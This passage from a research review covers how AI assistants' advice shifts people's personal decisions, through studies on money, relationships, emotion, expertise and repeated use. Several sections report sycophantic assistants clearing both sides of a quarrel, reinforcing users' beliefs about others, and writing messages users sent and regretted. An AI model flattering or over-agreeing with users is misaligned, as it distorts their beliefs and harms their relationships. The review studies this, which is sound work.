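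The stock index experiment suggests that people would rely less on a machine for decisions that seem to depend on feeling, such as whether to lend money to a brother. Describing the market as a matter of feeling cut reliance on the algorithm by almost half, even though the task was still to predict a number. The influence of machine advice therefore probably varies from one money decision to another. People may accept an assistant's view on which credit card is cheapest but ignore its view on the loan, or ask about the loan only to hear that they are being generous.

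### Relationships

Hardly any studies use the same measure to compare advice about relationships with advice about other areas of life. The Facebook ad study compared dating with finance, but it measured only interest in an adviser. In the UK trial, people reported following advice about relationships about as often as advice about health or careers, but each participant chose the topic, and people with different problems may differ in other ways.

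The experiments by Logg and colleagues offer an indirect comparison. Labeling advice as coming from an algorithm increased its weight less for romantic attraction, the most subjective task, than for the other tasks, but the differences are tiny and come from separate experiments. The subjectivity explanation and the dating ads both suggest that the label should have reduced the weight of advice about attraction, but it did not.

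The two results are compatible if subjectivity, like general aversion to machines, mainly affects whether people ask for the advice. Ruth has already chosen to ask, so the subject of her question probably reduces the assistant's influence less than the ads suggest.

Her belief that the friendship is unique could still limit the advice's influence. She knows things about her friend that she didn't think to type, so she has good reason to discount the assistant's advice if it seems generic.

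A direct test would have each participant bring one real problem from each of several areas, such as an ache, a debt and a quarrel. The researchers would randomly choose which of these the participant discussed with an assistant. Before and after the discussion, they would measure what the participant leaned toward doing about each problem and how certain they were, using the same scale for all the problems. A later check on what people did would be harder to interpret, because paying off a debt takes longer than sending an apology.

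### What can be compared

The table covers the main results that involve some measure of interest, intention or change.

| Domain | Outcome measured | Size of shift | Comparison used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health (Shekar and colleagues) | Stated tendency to follow advice, from 1 to 5 | 3.85 for inaccurate AI answers, 3.68 for doctors' (not significant) | Doctors' answers, with the source hidden |
| Health (Chen and colleagues) | Visits that ended in a prescription | −4.6 percentage points | Patients without access to the chatbot |
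| Health (Chen and colleagues) | Visits that included a test | +2.7 percentage points | Patients without access to the chatbot |
| Moral choices (Tamura and colleagues) | Reversal of a judgment | 32% and 37% of people | The same people before the counterargument |
| Money (Wolczynski and colleagues) | Switch to the recommended option | About 64% of people | The same people's first choice |
| Money (Castelo and colleagues) | Reliance on an algorithm's forecast | 0.22 with a subjective description, 0.41 with an objective one | The same task, described differently |
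| Money (Castelo and colleagues) | Clicks on an ad | 1.6% for the algorithm, 1.8% for a person | A human adviser |
| Relationships (Castelo and colleagues) | Clicks on an ad | 0.5% for the algorithm, 2.1% for a person | A human adviser |
| Relationships (Logg and colleagues) | Weight of advice on romantic attraction | 0.38 for the algorithm, 0.26 for people | The same advice, attributed to people |

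Only the two advertising rows can be used to compare different areas of life directly, and they measure interest in advice, not its influence. The prescription and test rows come from the same visits, so they can also be compared with each other, but both are about health.

The rows on reversing a moral judgment and switching a financial choice look comparable because both give the share of people who changed their answer after a machine contradicted them. They support at most the loose conclusion that people change their answer more readily when the advice is visibly better than their own. The remaining rows use different outcomes and different comparisons, so ranking them by size would be meaningless. For example, a 4.6-point fall in prescriptions at a working hospital may well be a more impressive effect than a 37% reversal rate in a hypothetical dilemma about a footbridge.

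## How expertise and self-confidence change the weight given to advice

People have good reason to give advice more weight when the adviser knows more than they do. Research on this often fails to separate how much a person knows, how sure they feel and how hard the question is. For example, Ruth knows her friend well but may still feel unsure of her judgment, and whether to confront a friend would be a hard question for anyone.

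How much weight a person should give advice depends directly only on how their knowledge compares with the adviser's. If the person's errors have a variance of v₁, the adviser's have a variance of v₂, and the errors are independent, the best weight for the advice is v₁/(v₁ + v₂). When the two are equally accurate, this weight is 0.5, and it stays at 0.5 if a harder question quadruples both variances. It rises to 0.8 if the question quadruples only the person's variance. Someone trying to work out what a friend was thinking therefore shouldn't defer to an assistant just because the question is hard, since the assistant can't be sure either.

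### Professionals who discounted good advice

Logg and colleagues compared 70 professionals who worked on US national security with 301 people recruited online. Everyone guessed a man's weight from a photograph and estimated the chances of three events, such as Britain formally starting its exit from the European Union before July 2017. They then saw advice, labelled as coming from either people or an algorithm, and answered again.

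The professionals gave the advice much less weight than the online participants did (a standardised difference of 0.60). The online participants moved further toward the algorithm's advice than toward people's, while the professionals moved less than 30% of the way toward either. The two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate when the advice came from people, but the online participants were more accurate when it came from an algorithm.

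The professionals' lower accuracy was clearly statistically significant, but the evidence that the gap depended on the source of the advice was weaker. The result is also based on only three events, and the advice was bad for one of them. It gave a 12% chance that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack before the end of 2016, and one did so two days before the year ended. The researchers scored forecasts from 0 (perfect) to 2 (certain and wrong), so someone who started at 50% and adopted that advice would have worsened their score from 0.5 to 1.55.

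It is also unclear whether the professionals discounted the advice because of what they knew. Their work gave them no obvious advantage on two of the questions, guessing a stranger's weight and forecasting Tesla's deliveries. When asked how often they made forecasts at work, they averaged only 3.7 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.3 for the online group. Almost all of them were men, and they were on average about seven years older than the online group. They may have discounted the advice because they were used to trusting their own judgment.

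People can respond sensibly to differences in knowledge. In *Taking Advice*, a 1997 paper by Harvey and Fischer, participants received a low, medium or high level of training before making judgments with an adviser's help. They took more advice from advisers with more experience than themselves, and the amount depended on the size of the difference. Even experienced participants took some advice from novices, apparently because they were reluctant to reject help completely. People may be less reluctant to reject a machine's help, although some are polite to chatbots too.

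People with some kinds of knowledge are more receptive to algorithms. In one experiment by Logg and colleagues, 202 people guessed a stranger's weight. Those who were better with numbers relied more on advice from an algorithm, but not on advice from other people. The correlation was weak (0.21).

### Hard questions

Gino and Moore (2007) reported that people give advice too much weight on hard tasks and too little on easy ones, whether they receive it automatically or have to ask for it. Later papers, including Gino and Schweitzer (2008), cited the finding as established. But in 2024 Moore wrote in Many Co-Authors' *Effects Of Task Difficulty On Use Of Advice*, an online record of where the paper's data came from, that Gino had collected and analysed the data, that a replication had failed to confirm the results, and that it was unclear what to think of the paper's claims. Moore had never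 had access to the raw data. The paper's weights are therefore a poor basis for any estimate.

*Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) provides better evidence. Across three experiments, about 1,500 participants estimated the number of people in photographs, which ranged from 15 to 5,000. Each participant saw five easy photographs and five hard ones. The advice was described as coming from either an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or the average guess of 5,000 people. In the first two experiments, it was always the correct number.

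In the first experiment, the weight people gave to advice was about 0.15 higher for hard pictures than for easy ones. People were also about 0.6 points less confident about the hard pictures, on a four-point scale. In an analysis that adjusted for confidence and other factors, the effect of difficulty was still 0.08, so lower confidence probably explains only part of the difference in weight.

Difficulty also slightly increased the advantage of the algorithm label. In the first experiment, the label raised the weight of advice by 0.11 on easy pictures and by 0.04 more on hard ones, and this extra amount was almost the same in all three experiments. Most of the effect of difficulty therefore applies to advice from any source. Participants who were better at the task did not respond differently to the label.

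The third experiment is more worrying for personal advice, because people relied on advice more when the question was hard and were also worse at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. Half of the advice was correct and half was twice the true number. On easy pictures, people gave the correct advice about 0.11 more weight, but the estimates imply that this preference disappeared on hard ones.

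Logg and colleagues found no link between how difficult people thought it was to guess a stranger's weight and how much advice they took. But everyone in that experiment saw the same photograph, so only the perceived difficulty varied. Bogert and colleagues ran a stronger test by varying the difficulty of the task itself. They warn that people may be less comfortable relying on algorithms when a task calls for subjective judgment, as Ruth's does.

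### Feeling unsure

People are more likely to ask a chatbot for advice when they feel unsure of themselves, and the advice then makes them more confident. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch had people plan events such as a dinner party or a camping trip. In the first study, 200 Americans could request a plan written by GPT-4. Those who requested one tended to have less confidence in themselves and more in the AI. In the second study, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not, and receiving it raised their confidence in both the AI and themselves.

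This extra confidence was not fully justified. The researchers had removed an important step from each of GPT-4's plans. People who chose or relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans, but they didn't check the advice thoroughly and missed key information. If Ruth asks an assistant because she feels unsure, she may then feel she has thought the matter through, even if neither she nor the assistant has considered what her friend might say.

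Low confidence also seems to make people more likely to change their minds, although the evidence is mixed. In the trolley experiment by Tamura and colleagues, people who were less confident in their first judgment were more likely to reverse it when asked about diverting the trolley, but not when asked about pushing a man off a bridge. People who had found the decision difficult were more likely to reverse it in both cases. However, older participants were surer of their judgments than younger ones and changed them at least as often. On diverting the trolley, 39% of older participants reversed their judgment, compared with 23% of younger ones. Among the people guessing a stranger's weight, initial confidence was not clearly linked to how much they followed advice.

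The clearest result with an AI adviser comes from the personal finance experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues. When the AI always gave advice, people who rated their own financial skills highly were about half as likely as others to switch to the recommended option. The recommendations were always good, so this confidence probably led some of them to make worse choices. Overconfident people may do better when the advice is bad, but the experiment could not test this.

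These results mostly concern advice that contradicts people. Low confidence could matter differently when an assistant agrees, because someone who is only slightly leaning toward confronting a friend can become much more sure about it. Agreement can hardly increase the confidence of someone who is already certain, but it might still stop them from having second thoughts.

### Who the expert is in a quarrel

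An assistant has probably learned more about how quarrels between friends usually go than Ruth ever will, but she knows far more about this friend, and the assistant has only the information she gives it. Because their expertise covers different parts of the question, a single weight of advice is a poor guide to how much she should listen.

Suppose Ruth's judgment has an error variance of 100, with 60 from mistakes about what happened between her and the friend and 40 from mistakes about how people usually react to being confronted. The assistant accepts her story, so it repeats her mistakes about the events, but its mistakes about how people react have a variance of only 10. The best weight for her to give its advice is 40/(40 + 10), or 0.8, but this only reduces her error variance to 68. An equally accurate adviser with independent information would reduce it to about 41, even though she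 should give that adviser a lower weight of 0.59.

If Ruth also leaves out facts that matter, the assistant makes mistakes that she wouldn't. If these mistakes add 30 to its error variance, the best weight for her to give its advice falls to 0.5, and using that weight reduces her error variance only to 80. Ideally, she would accept most of what the assistant says about how to start a difficult conversation and little of what it says about her friend's motives.

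People don't seem to be very good at adjusting how closely they follow an algorithm when they have information it lacks. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, by Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, describes an experiment in which participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. They sometimes had useful information that the algorithm lacked, but they tended to give its predictions the same weight either way. They therefore followed it too closely when they had extra information and not closely enough when they didn't, which increased their errors by 20 to 61%.

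In a second experiment, showing people what information the algorithm had used reduced their errors by 25%. In a third, encouraging them to depart from its prediction only because of information it lacked reduced errors by 34%. Ruth could similarly ask the assistant which facts its advice depends on and check whether she has left any out. This won't help if she has misremembered the facts or never knew them.

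Hearing only one side of the story is a particular problem when the assistant judges who is at fault. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) tested this with 1,591 conflicts from the Reddit forum, each told once from the original poster's side and once from the other person's. The baseline assistant cleared both people of blame in 25% of the pairs. A strongly sycophantic version did so in 63%, and even a version meant to be objective did in 19%. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) treats clearing both people in this way as the clearest sign of excessive agreement, because it requires inconsistent moral judgments.

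Some of them may have a more innocent cause, because people choose different details when they tell their own side. Either way, if Ruth's friend has also asked an assistant about the quarrel, the friend may have been told that Ruth was at fault. Ruth knows the quarrel from the inside, so she should discount a verdict based on so little information, even one that matches her own view.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have varied how much chatbot users knew about a personal conflict and measured how far they followed the advice. Researchers could do this by having participants read a long exchange of messages between two friends and showing the chatbot only part of it. If people use their extra knowledge well, they should give the advice less weight when the chatbot has seen fewer of the messages.

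### Experience with AI

Frequent users of AI might be more easily led because they trust it, or less easily led because they have learned how it slants its advice. In the UK trial, more frequent chatbot users were slightly more likely to report following the advice. In the 30-task experiment, the ordinary assistant brought frequent users' choices closer together than it did other people's. Either explanation could account for these results, or people may use chatbots often because they were already inclined to take their advice.

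Other studies found that people who know about algorithms take less advice, or found no difference. In the experiment with security professionals, those who were more certain that they knew what an algorithm was took less advice from both algorithms and humans, so the result may reflect general self-assurance. In the trolley experiment, having used a language model did not predict who changed their mind. However, 84% of the younger participants had used one, compared with 12% of the older ones, so the researchers could hardly separate experience from age.

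*Tailored to you* (2026), a trial of personalised assistants, found the same main results after adjusting for how often participants used AI. Differences in AI use between the groups are therefore unlikely to explain those results, but the adjustment doesn't show whether frequent users responded differently.

Knowing that an assistant is biased does not seem to be enough to protect people from its influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels changed how people saw a sycophantic assistant but did not make it less influential. The researchers compared three kinds of label with no label, and required evidence against even a small benefit (0.15 standard deviations) before concluding that a label didn't help. The paper also cites a study in which a short course in AI literacy did not reduce people's reliance on ChatGPT's wrong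 recommendations. Months of use might teach people more than a label does, but only if they find out when the assistant has misled them, which is rare with personal advice.

Conlon and Schwardmann's mathematical model could help tell the two explanations apart. In the model, users subtract the slant they expect from the advice, then give the corrected advice some weight. Suppose Ruth and Daniel again start at 70 and 30. As newcomers, they give the corrected advice a weight of 0.2 and expect a slant of 5 points. Experience could raise either the weight to 0.4 or the expected slant to 15 points.

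| Users | Change in the gap, actual slant of 10 | Change in the gap, actual slant of 30 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Newcomers | −6 | +2 |
| Experienced users who trust the assistant more | −12 | +4 |
| Experienced users who expect more slant | −10 | −2 |

Experience can make people trust an assistant more or expect more slant from it. With a moderately slanted assistant, both effects bring people closer together, so that result cannot show which one occurred. With a heavily slanted assistant, extra trust leaves people further apart than newcomers are, while expecting more slant still brings them closer together. In the 30-task experiment, frequent and infrequent users responded about equally to the more sycophantic assistant. This fits extra trust slightly better, but the estimates are too imprecise to show which explanation is right.

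A better experiment would randomly assign people who rarely use AI to spend several weeks with or without an assistant, then have both groups discuss new decisions with a heavily slanted assistant. The researchers would also ask participants beforehand how often they expected the assistant to take their side. Random assignment would rule out the explanation that people who like taking advice use AI more.

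## Whether strong emotion and high stakes increase influence

People often ask for personal advice when they are upset, which could make them easier to influence. In experiments, anxious people took more advice than calm people, and angry people may have taken less. But participants were only guessing things like a stranger's weight, and nobody can now check the data behind the best-known results. The claim that distress gives a chatbot more influence over personal decisions is an inference from this work and from patterns in real conversations. There is even less evidence that high stakes increase its influence.

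Emotion unrelated to a decision, which psychologists call incidental emotion, can still affect how people take advice. Ruth would feel it if a parking ticket had put her in a bad mood before she asked about her friend. Her anger at the friend is integral emotion, because it comes from the matter she is deciding. The stakes are the size of the consequences, which can be large without arousing much feeling. Ruth's choice of pension may affect her life more than the quarrel does, but it will probably upset her less.

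### Anger and gratitude

*Blinded by Anger or Feeling the Love* (Gino and Schweitzer, 2008) tested the effect of emotion unrelated to the task on 109 students. The students guessed three strangers' weights from photographs, then watched a film clip of less than four minutes. One group saw a man treated unfairly, another saw a man's coworkers do him an unexpected favour, and a third saw fish at the Great Barrier Reef. The first two groups also wrote about how they would feel in the man's place. Everyone then saw guesses that supposedly came from another participant, all within ten pounds of the true weights, and guessed again.

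The average weight of advice was 0.17 in the angry group, 0.27 in the neutral group and 0.55 in the grateful group. A second experiment with 107 people produced almost the same weights (0.18, 0.26 and 0.52). Its participants knew almost nothing about the adviser, but they also rated how far they trusted this person, for example to repay a $40 loan. Trust averaged 4.7 out of 7 in the grateful group, 2.8 in the neutral group and 2.4 in the angry group. These differences in trust statistically accounted for most of the difference in advice-taking between the angry and grateful groups.

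These effects are surprisingly large. In the meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues, describing an adviser as high-quality rather than neutrally raised the weight people gave the advice by about 0.11. Watching a film about a stranger's coworkers apparently raised it by more than twice that amount.

The original data are also unavailable. Schweitzer told Many Co-Authors, a project that publishes such answers without vetting them, that Gino was involved in collecting the data for both experiments. He said he never had access to the raw data and does not have the data needed to reproduce the results. These problems make replications more important, but they do not show that the results are wrong.

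One attempt to reproduce the effect failed. *Influence of Emotions on Advice Taking and Emotional Intelligence as Potential Moderator* (Kalker, 2020), a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, recruited 152 people online and induced the same emotions. The weight of advice was 0.31 in the grateful group, 0.29 in the neutral and 0.28 in the angry, and the differences were not statistically significant. If the groups were about equal in size, the 95% interval for the gap between grateful and angry people is about −0.04 to 0.10. A small effect is still possible, but the 2008 gap of 0.38 is far outside this range.

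The neutral group in Kalker's experiment felt almost as grateful as it felt neutral, which may have hidden some of the effect of gratitude. This can't explain why the grateful and angry groups gave advice such similar weight, because those two groups did feel the intended emotions. In a further analysis, people who reported more anger gave advice slightly more weight, the opposite of the 2008 result.

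Other experiments support the direction of the original pattern. According to the blog post *The conditions for sharing help in your organisation*, people accepted advice more readily when they felt grateful than when they felt angry, and when they felt ashamed than when they felt proud. Ruth might therefore be more open to advice if she is ashamed of her own part in the quarrel than if she is angry about her friend's.

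### Anxiety and the ability to recognise bad advice

Anxiety seems to affect advice-taking differently from anger, although both are unpleasant. *Anxiety, Advice, and the Ability to Discern* (Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer, 2012) reports eight experiments on anxiety. In the first, 102 students guessed strangers' weights, then watched either a video of a mountain-climbing accident or a neutral one of fish. When offered advice, 90% of the anxious group and 72% of the neutral group asked for it. Among those who asked, the average weight of advice was 0.55 in the anxious group and 0.39 in the neutral group.

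The later experiments induced anxiety in other ways. In one, 79 students listened to music while working on a difficult maths problem. Of those who heard the theme from *Psycho*, 68% chose the answer an adviser had recommended, compared with 41% of those who heard Handel. In another, 127 students watched a frightening, infuriating or neutral clip. Compared with the neutral group, the anxious group took more advice and was less confident in its own estimates, while the angry group took less advice and was more confident.

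Gino and colleagues argue that anxiety increases advice-taking by lowering self-confidence. They also considered whether anxious people take more advice because they think less clearly. Anxious participants did worse on a test of naming a word's colour while ignoring its meaning, but their scores did not predict how much advice they took.

Anxious people seemed unable to tell good advisers from bad ones, which is the most worrying result for personal advice. In two experiments, with 118 and 139 participants, people estimated the value of coins in a jar, then wrote about either a time they had felt very anxious or how they usually spent their evenings. Before participants received advice, the researchers told them something about the adviser.

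| What participants learned about the adviser | Weight of advice, neutral group | Weight of advice, anxious group |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accurate 80% of the time | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Accurate 50% of the time | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Earned money if the participant was accurate | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Earned money if the participant guessed too high | 0.15 | 0.61 |

Anxious participants gave advisers they had reason to doubt as much weight as other advisers, while neutral participants gave them much less. This effect of anxiety was statistically significant when the doubt was about the adviser's accuracy, but only marginally significant when it was about a conflict of interest.

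These data are unavailable too. According to Many Co-Authors, neither Brooks nor Schweitzer has the data needed to reproduce any of the eight experiments. Both said that Gino was involved in collecting the data for five of them, and neither knew whether she was involved in the other three. Brooks once had the raw data for the experiment on the adviser's accuracy but no longer does.

A Chinese study supports part of the anxiety result. In *Influence of anxiety and the degree of benevolence on advice-taking*, Zhang, Du and Wang (2015) found in an experiment with 127 students that they took more advice when they felt anxious than when they were in a neutral state. In a second experiment, with 120 participants, being a generally anxious person made no difference to how much advice people took. They also varied how well-meaning the adviser seemed, and anxiety did not significantly change how much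 this mattered. If anxious people could not tell whom to trust, the adviser's apparent intentions should have mattered less to them. The experiment may have been too small to detect such a difference, but it does not support the claim that anxiety makes people less discerning.

### Emotion about the decision itself

Gino and Schweitzer expected emotion to have a much greater effect outside the laboratory. Incidental emotion fades, and people may realise that it came from something else, such as a film. Emotion about the decision itself has no unrelated source and keeps coming back, since Ruth will get angry again each time she thinks about her friend. This is reasonable, but their experiments didn't test it. People also have more reason to think carefully about real decisions and know more that they can weigh against the advice, which could make the effect smaller.

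Emotion about a decision can change what people want from an adviser. *Who Listens to AI?* (Shu, Jia and He, 2026) cites work by White (2005) on high-stakes decisions. People sought advice from experts when these decisions were not emotionally difficult, but preferred advisers who seemed mainly kind when the decisions were very emotionally difficult. They were also more confident then that the kind advisers' advice was accurate. An agreeable assistant can seem both kind and expert, so it might appeal to people in either state, but this is speculation because White's experiments predate chatbots.

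The effect of anger might also depend on whether advice agrees with a person or contradicts them, and the weight-guessing experiments tested only advice that contradicted people. If anger makes people surer of themselves, Ruth will be harder to talk out of a confrontation while she is furious. An assistant that takes her side won't meet that resistance, and it could keep her angry for longer. Angry people may therefore still be influenced by an agreeable assistant, even though they were less receptive to advice in the laboratory.

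### Attachment anxiety and advice from AI

Shu and colleagues studied a more lasting kind of anxiety called attachment anxiety, which is a tendency to worry about being rejected or left by people one is close to. In their first experiment, 196 people completed a questionnaire about it and estimated a person's weight from a photograph, then estimated again after seeing advice from either an AI or a human. People with more attachment anxiety relied more on the AI's advice, but they relied on the human's advice about as much as anyone else did. Attachment avoidance, a tendency to keep other people at a distance, made no clear difference to which source people preferred.

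The second experiment is better evidence of cause because the researchers randomly assigned 248 people to tasks meant to bring out secure, anxious or avoidant feelings about relationships. The participants then did the same estimation task, and the results followed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that AI appeals to people with attachment anxiety because it seems objective and cannot reject them.

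Shu and colleagues warn that people with high attachment anxiety could adopt wrong advice, but they present this as a possible risk rather than an experimental finding. Relying more on AI would do harm only if the AI was wrong or if people ignored better advice as a result.

This seems to be the closest that researchers have come to changing people's emotional state before an AI advises them. But the advice was about a stranger's weight, and there was no conversation. One longer trial randomly assigned people to discuss emotional topics with a chatbot, but assigning topics changes the subject of the conversation as well as how people feel. A more direct test would make some people anxious and others calm, then have a chatbot advise them all on a similar personal problem.

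### Signs of deference in real conversations

Real conversations include people in much greater distress than any laboratory would cause. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that users were handing their judgment over to Claude. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the team used Claude models to rate the conversations so that nobody had to read them.

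The researchers rated each of three risks as none, mild, moderate or severe. A conversation could leave the user with false beliefs, the user could let the assistant make moral judgments for them, or the user could let it decide how to act in matters that involve their values. For the third risk, regularly asking "what should I do" about significant decisions counted as moderate, and handing over many decisions in different areas of life counted as severe.

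| Finding in Sharma and colleagues | Share of conversations |
|---|---:|
| Severe risk of false beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that the user had adopted false beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Severely vulnerable user, such as someone in acute crisis | About 0.3% |
| Any moderate or severe risk, relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| Any moderate or severe risk, health and wellness | About 5% |
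| Any moderate or severe risk, software development | Under 1% |

Some users repeatedly asked Claude for romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges and seemed to send them word for word. Claude also told them when to send the messages, for example "wait 3-4 hours". Some users who had sent messages Claude wrote later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Conversations that risked distorting the user's beliefs most often did so because Claude agreed with the user too readily. The beliefs were usually about what another person was thinking or feeling. An assistant would run the same risk if it accepted Ruth's theory about why her friend repeated the story.

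The risks were more common among users who were vulnerable, depended on Claude, were emotionally attached to it or treated it as an authority. These users were also more likely to show signs of actual harm, especially if they were attached to Claude or deferred to it. This is the most direct evidence that distress and deference to a chatbot occur together.

Some of the connection comes from how the researchers defined their terms. Their description of a moderately vulnerable user includes someone whose ability to make decisions is impaired, and their examples of treating Claude as an authority include saying "you know better than me". Users with impaired decision-making are almost bound to look as if they are handing over their judgment. The same model also rated both vulnerability and treating Claude as an authority from the same conversation, so an alarming transcript could have raised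 both ratings. The conversation could also have caused the distress, since many of the conversations that distorted users' beliefs got worse as they went on.

The model's ratings are only approximate. More than 95% were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A model that always gave a rating of "mild" would fail only when the human's rating was "severe".

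Signs of actual harm are rare partly because a transcript seldom shows what happened next. If Ruth follows bad advice and loses her friend, she may never go back to tell Claude. The researchers therefore think their figures are probably too low. The figures also don't measure how often people follow advice, because they exclude anyone who did what Claude suggested and was happy with the result. They can't show how many of the harmed users would have made the same mistake without Claude.

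### Why high stakes are hard to test

Researchers can randomly assign people to different assistants, but not to a divorce or a cancer diagnosis. They could ask people to imagine one, but imagined consequences may not frighten them. They could also vary how much money depends on an answer, but few could afford sums that would matter to people as much as a marriage. In the anxiety experiments, an accurate guess usually earned participants a dollar or two.

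Distress is also ethically hard to randomise. Researchers can show participants a tense film clip because its effects soon wear off. But making someone despair and then giving them an assistant that endorses whatever they want to do would be dangerous, and a responsible researcher would exclude the people whose reactions matter most.

Correlational evidence can show how common a pattern is and which users to worry about, but it can't separate the effect of distress from the effects of other circumstances that accompany it. A person in crisis may rely on a chatbot because they are distressed, because they have nobody else to ask, or because the problem is unusually difficult. For the same reason, the fact that people in the UK trial followed advice less often when their problems were very severe doesn't show that severity makes people cautious.

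A safer experiment would recruit people who are already distressed and randomly assign them to an ordinary assistant or a more careful one, which might suggest waiting a day or ask what the other person would say. Repeating the experiment with calmer people would show how much the choice of assistant matters in each group. The comparison between the groups would still be correlational, because distressed people differ from calm people in other ways.

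Until someone runs such experiments, we can learn little about people in crisis from average effects. Suppose an agreeable assistant raises most people's certainty by 0.1 standard deviations but raises the certainty of people in crisis by 1 standard deviation. If one participant in 300 is in crisis, roughly the share of severely vulnerable users in the Claude conversations, the average increase is 0.103 standard deviations, which nobody would distinguish from 0.1.

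Analysing these people separately would require a very large sample. Researchers would need about 125 people in crisis to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.5 standard deviations. If one in 300 participants were in crisis, they would have to recruit about 38,000. The share is probably higher among people who ask for personal advice, because the Claude figure also covers conversations about things like software. But even at one in 30, researchers would need almost 4,000 participants, more than in any of the experiments on agreeable assistants described so far.

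## What repeated use and personal information add

Repeated use seems to make people only slightly more willing to act on an assistant's advice. It could still add a lot to an assistant's total influence, because people who keep coming back ask about more decisions. Three trials have followed people for five days to four weeks. All three paid participants to return, so they are better evidence of how repeated conversations affect people than of how many conversations people would choose to have.

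### Five days of relationship advice

In the Google DeepMind trial reported in *Tailored to you*, 992 people talked to a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the model. The unpersonalised version started afresh each day, and the memory version received summaries of the participant's earlier conversations. The questionnaire version received a summary of what the participant had said before the trial about their personality, values, work and recent life.

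After each conversation, participants rated their agreement with "I would act on the advice that the AI chatbot gave me today" on a seven-point scale. With the unpersonalised version, ratings rose by about 0.08 points per session. The table shows ratings calculated from the researchers' estimates, relative to the unpersonalised version's first session.

| Version in the five-day trial | First session | Fifth session |
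|---|---:|---:|
| Unpersonalised | 0 | +0.32 |
| Memory | −0.34 | +0.06 |
| Questionnaire | −0.39 | +0.13 |

The researchers report standardised effects of 0.08 for the rise per session, and −0.35 and −0.41 for the lower starting points of the memory and questionnaire versions. These are larger than most studies would report for the same data, because the researchers divided by the variation left after removing stable differences between people. Dividing by the full spread of individual ratings, about 1.5 points, gives roughly 0.05 per session, −0.23 for the memory version and −0.26 for the questionnaire version. On this scale, the rise over all five days is about 0.2, a small effect.

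Some of the rise may come from the topics. The listed topic for the first day was the foundations of a healthy relationship, and for the fifth day it was planning a difficult conversation with someone. Advice about what to say to a particular person is easier to act on than a discussion of ideals. If everyone took the topics in that order, the trial cannot separate the effect of repeated use from that of more practical topics.

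Personal information does not easily explain why people were at first less willing to follow the personalised versions' advice. The researchers suggest that people may resist advice from an assistant that seems to know them before they have got used to it. But the memory version had nothing to remember on the first day, and people were almost as reluctant to act on its advice as on the questionnaire version's. Both versions had the same long instructions on how to personalise replies, which the researchers acknowledge may explain the first-day difference.

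In the UK trial, by contrast, the share of people who followed the advice was about four percentage points higher when the assistant had personal information. One trial measured what people intended to do that day, while the other measured what they reported weeks later that they had done. People in the UK trial also brought their own problems, so personal details may have been more useful to the assistant. Neither result is large, and together they give little reason to think that personal information reliably makes people follow advice.

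Personal information could still matter in other ways. Participants disclosed more about themselves in each successive conversation, and disclosures rose faster with the memory version. Over a few months, Ruth could give her assistant much of the friendship's history that it lacked when she first asked about the quarrel, but only her side of it. Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that personalisation can also make assistants more sycophantic, but the five-day trial was not designed to separate the effects of personalisation from those of sycophancy.

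### Accepting suggestions and asking other people

After the last session, the DeepMind researchers tested whether participants had become less careful about an AI's suggestions. They asked participants for up to 20 uses for a paperclip and offered money for each one that was physically possible, with a bonus if all were. An assistant suggested ten uses that the researchers considered plausible, such as resetting a router, and ten they considered impossible, such as slicing bread.

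People who had used the version with memory accepted, on average, about 0.5 more of the assistant's plausible suggestions for using a paperclip than people who had used the unpersonalised version (a standardised effect of 0.17). They did not accept significantly more impossible suggestions (0.05). If the first result is real, they had become more willing to use the assistant's help without becoming worse at spotting its mistakes. But the researchers had not planned that comparison and did not correct it for the many others they made. The list of impossible uses is also debatable, since it includes replacing a compass needle, which a magnetised steel paperclip can do. And people can judge a use for a paperclip by imagining it, which is much harder with advice about a friend.

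The researchers also asked how comfortable participants would be seeking personal advice from different sources. After the five days, and with adjustment for earlier answers, people with the unpersonalised version were 0.62 points less comfortable asking a friend than asking the chatbot, 0.66 points less comfortable asking an expert such as a therapist, and 1.26 points less comfortable asking an acquaintance. Compared with that group, people with the questionnaire version were 0.30 points more comfortable asking an expert and perhaps a little more comfortable asking a friend.

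The researchers interpret this as a fall in comfort with human advisers that the questionnaire version prevented. The trial had no group without an assistant, so it cannot show that talking to an AI caused a fall. The researchers also asked about AI chatbots in general before the trial, but afterwards asked about the one the participant had just used for five days. This change may have made the chatbot look better compared with the humans.

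### Three weeks with an agreeable assistant

The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues is a better test of the effect of agreement, because it compared a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one, a challenging one and no AI at all. It had 1,364 American participants. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations over three weeks, each about a topic they picked from a list of 16. The researchers chose topics that involved something possibly unwise the person had done or was considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. An assistant that approves of everything could do some harm in such cases. All three assistants were versions of GPT-4o, and none remembered earlier conversations.

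Participants with the sycophantic assistant reported stronger intentions to act on its advice than those with the neutral or the challenging one. This is the most direct evidence that agreement makes people more willing to follow advice, but the paper does not report the size of the difference. With about 340 people in each group, the estimated difference would have needed to be at least about 0.15 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so it was probably at least that large. Based on Webb and Sheeran's ratio between effects on intention and effects on behaviour, an effect of 0.15 on intention would mean an effect of about 0.08 on behaviour. With an effect of that size, if half of the people with a neutral assistant acted on its advice, about 53% of those with a sycophantic one would.

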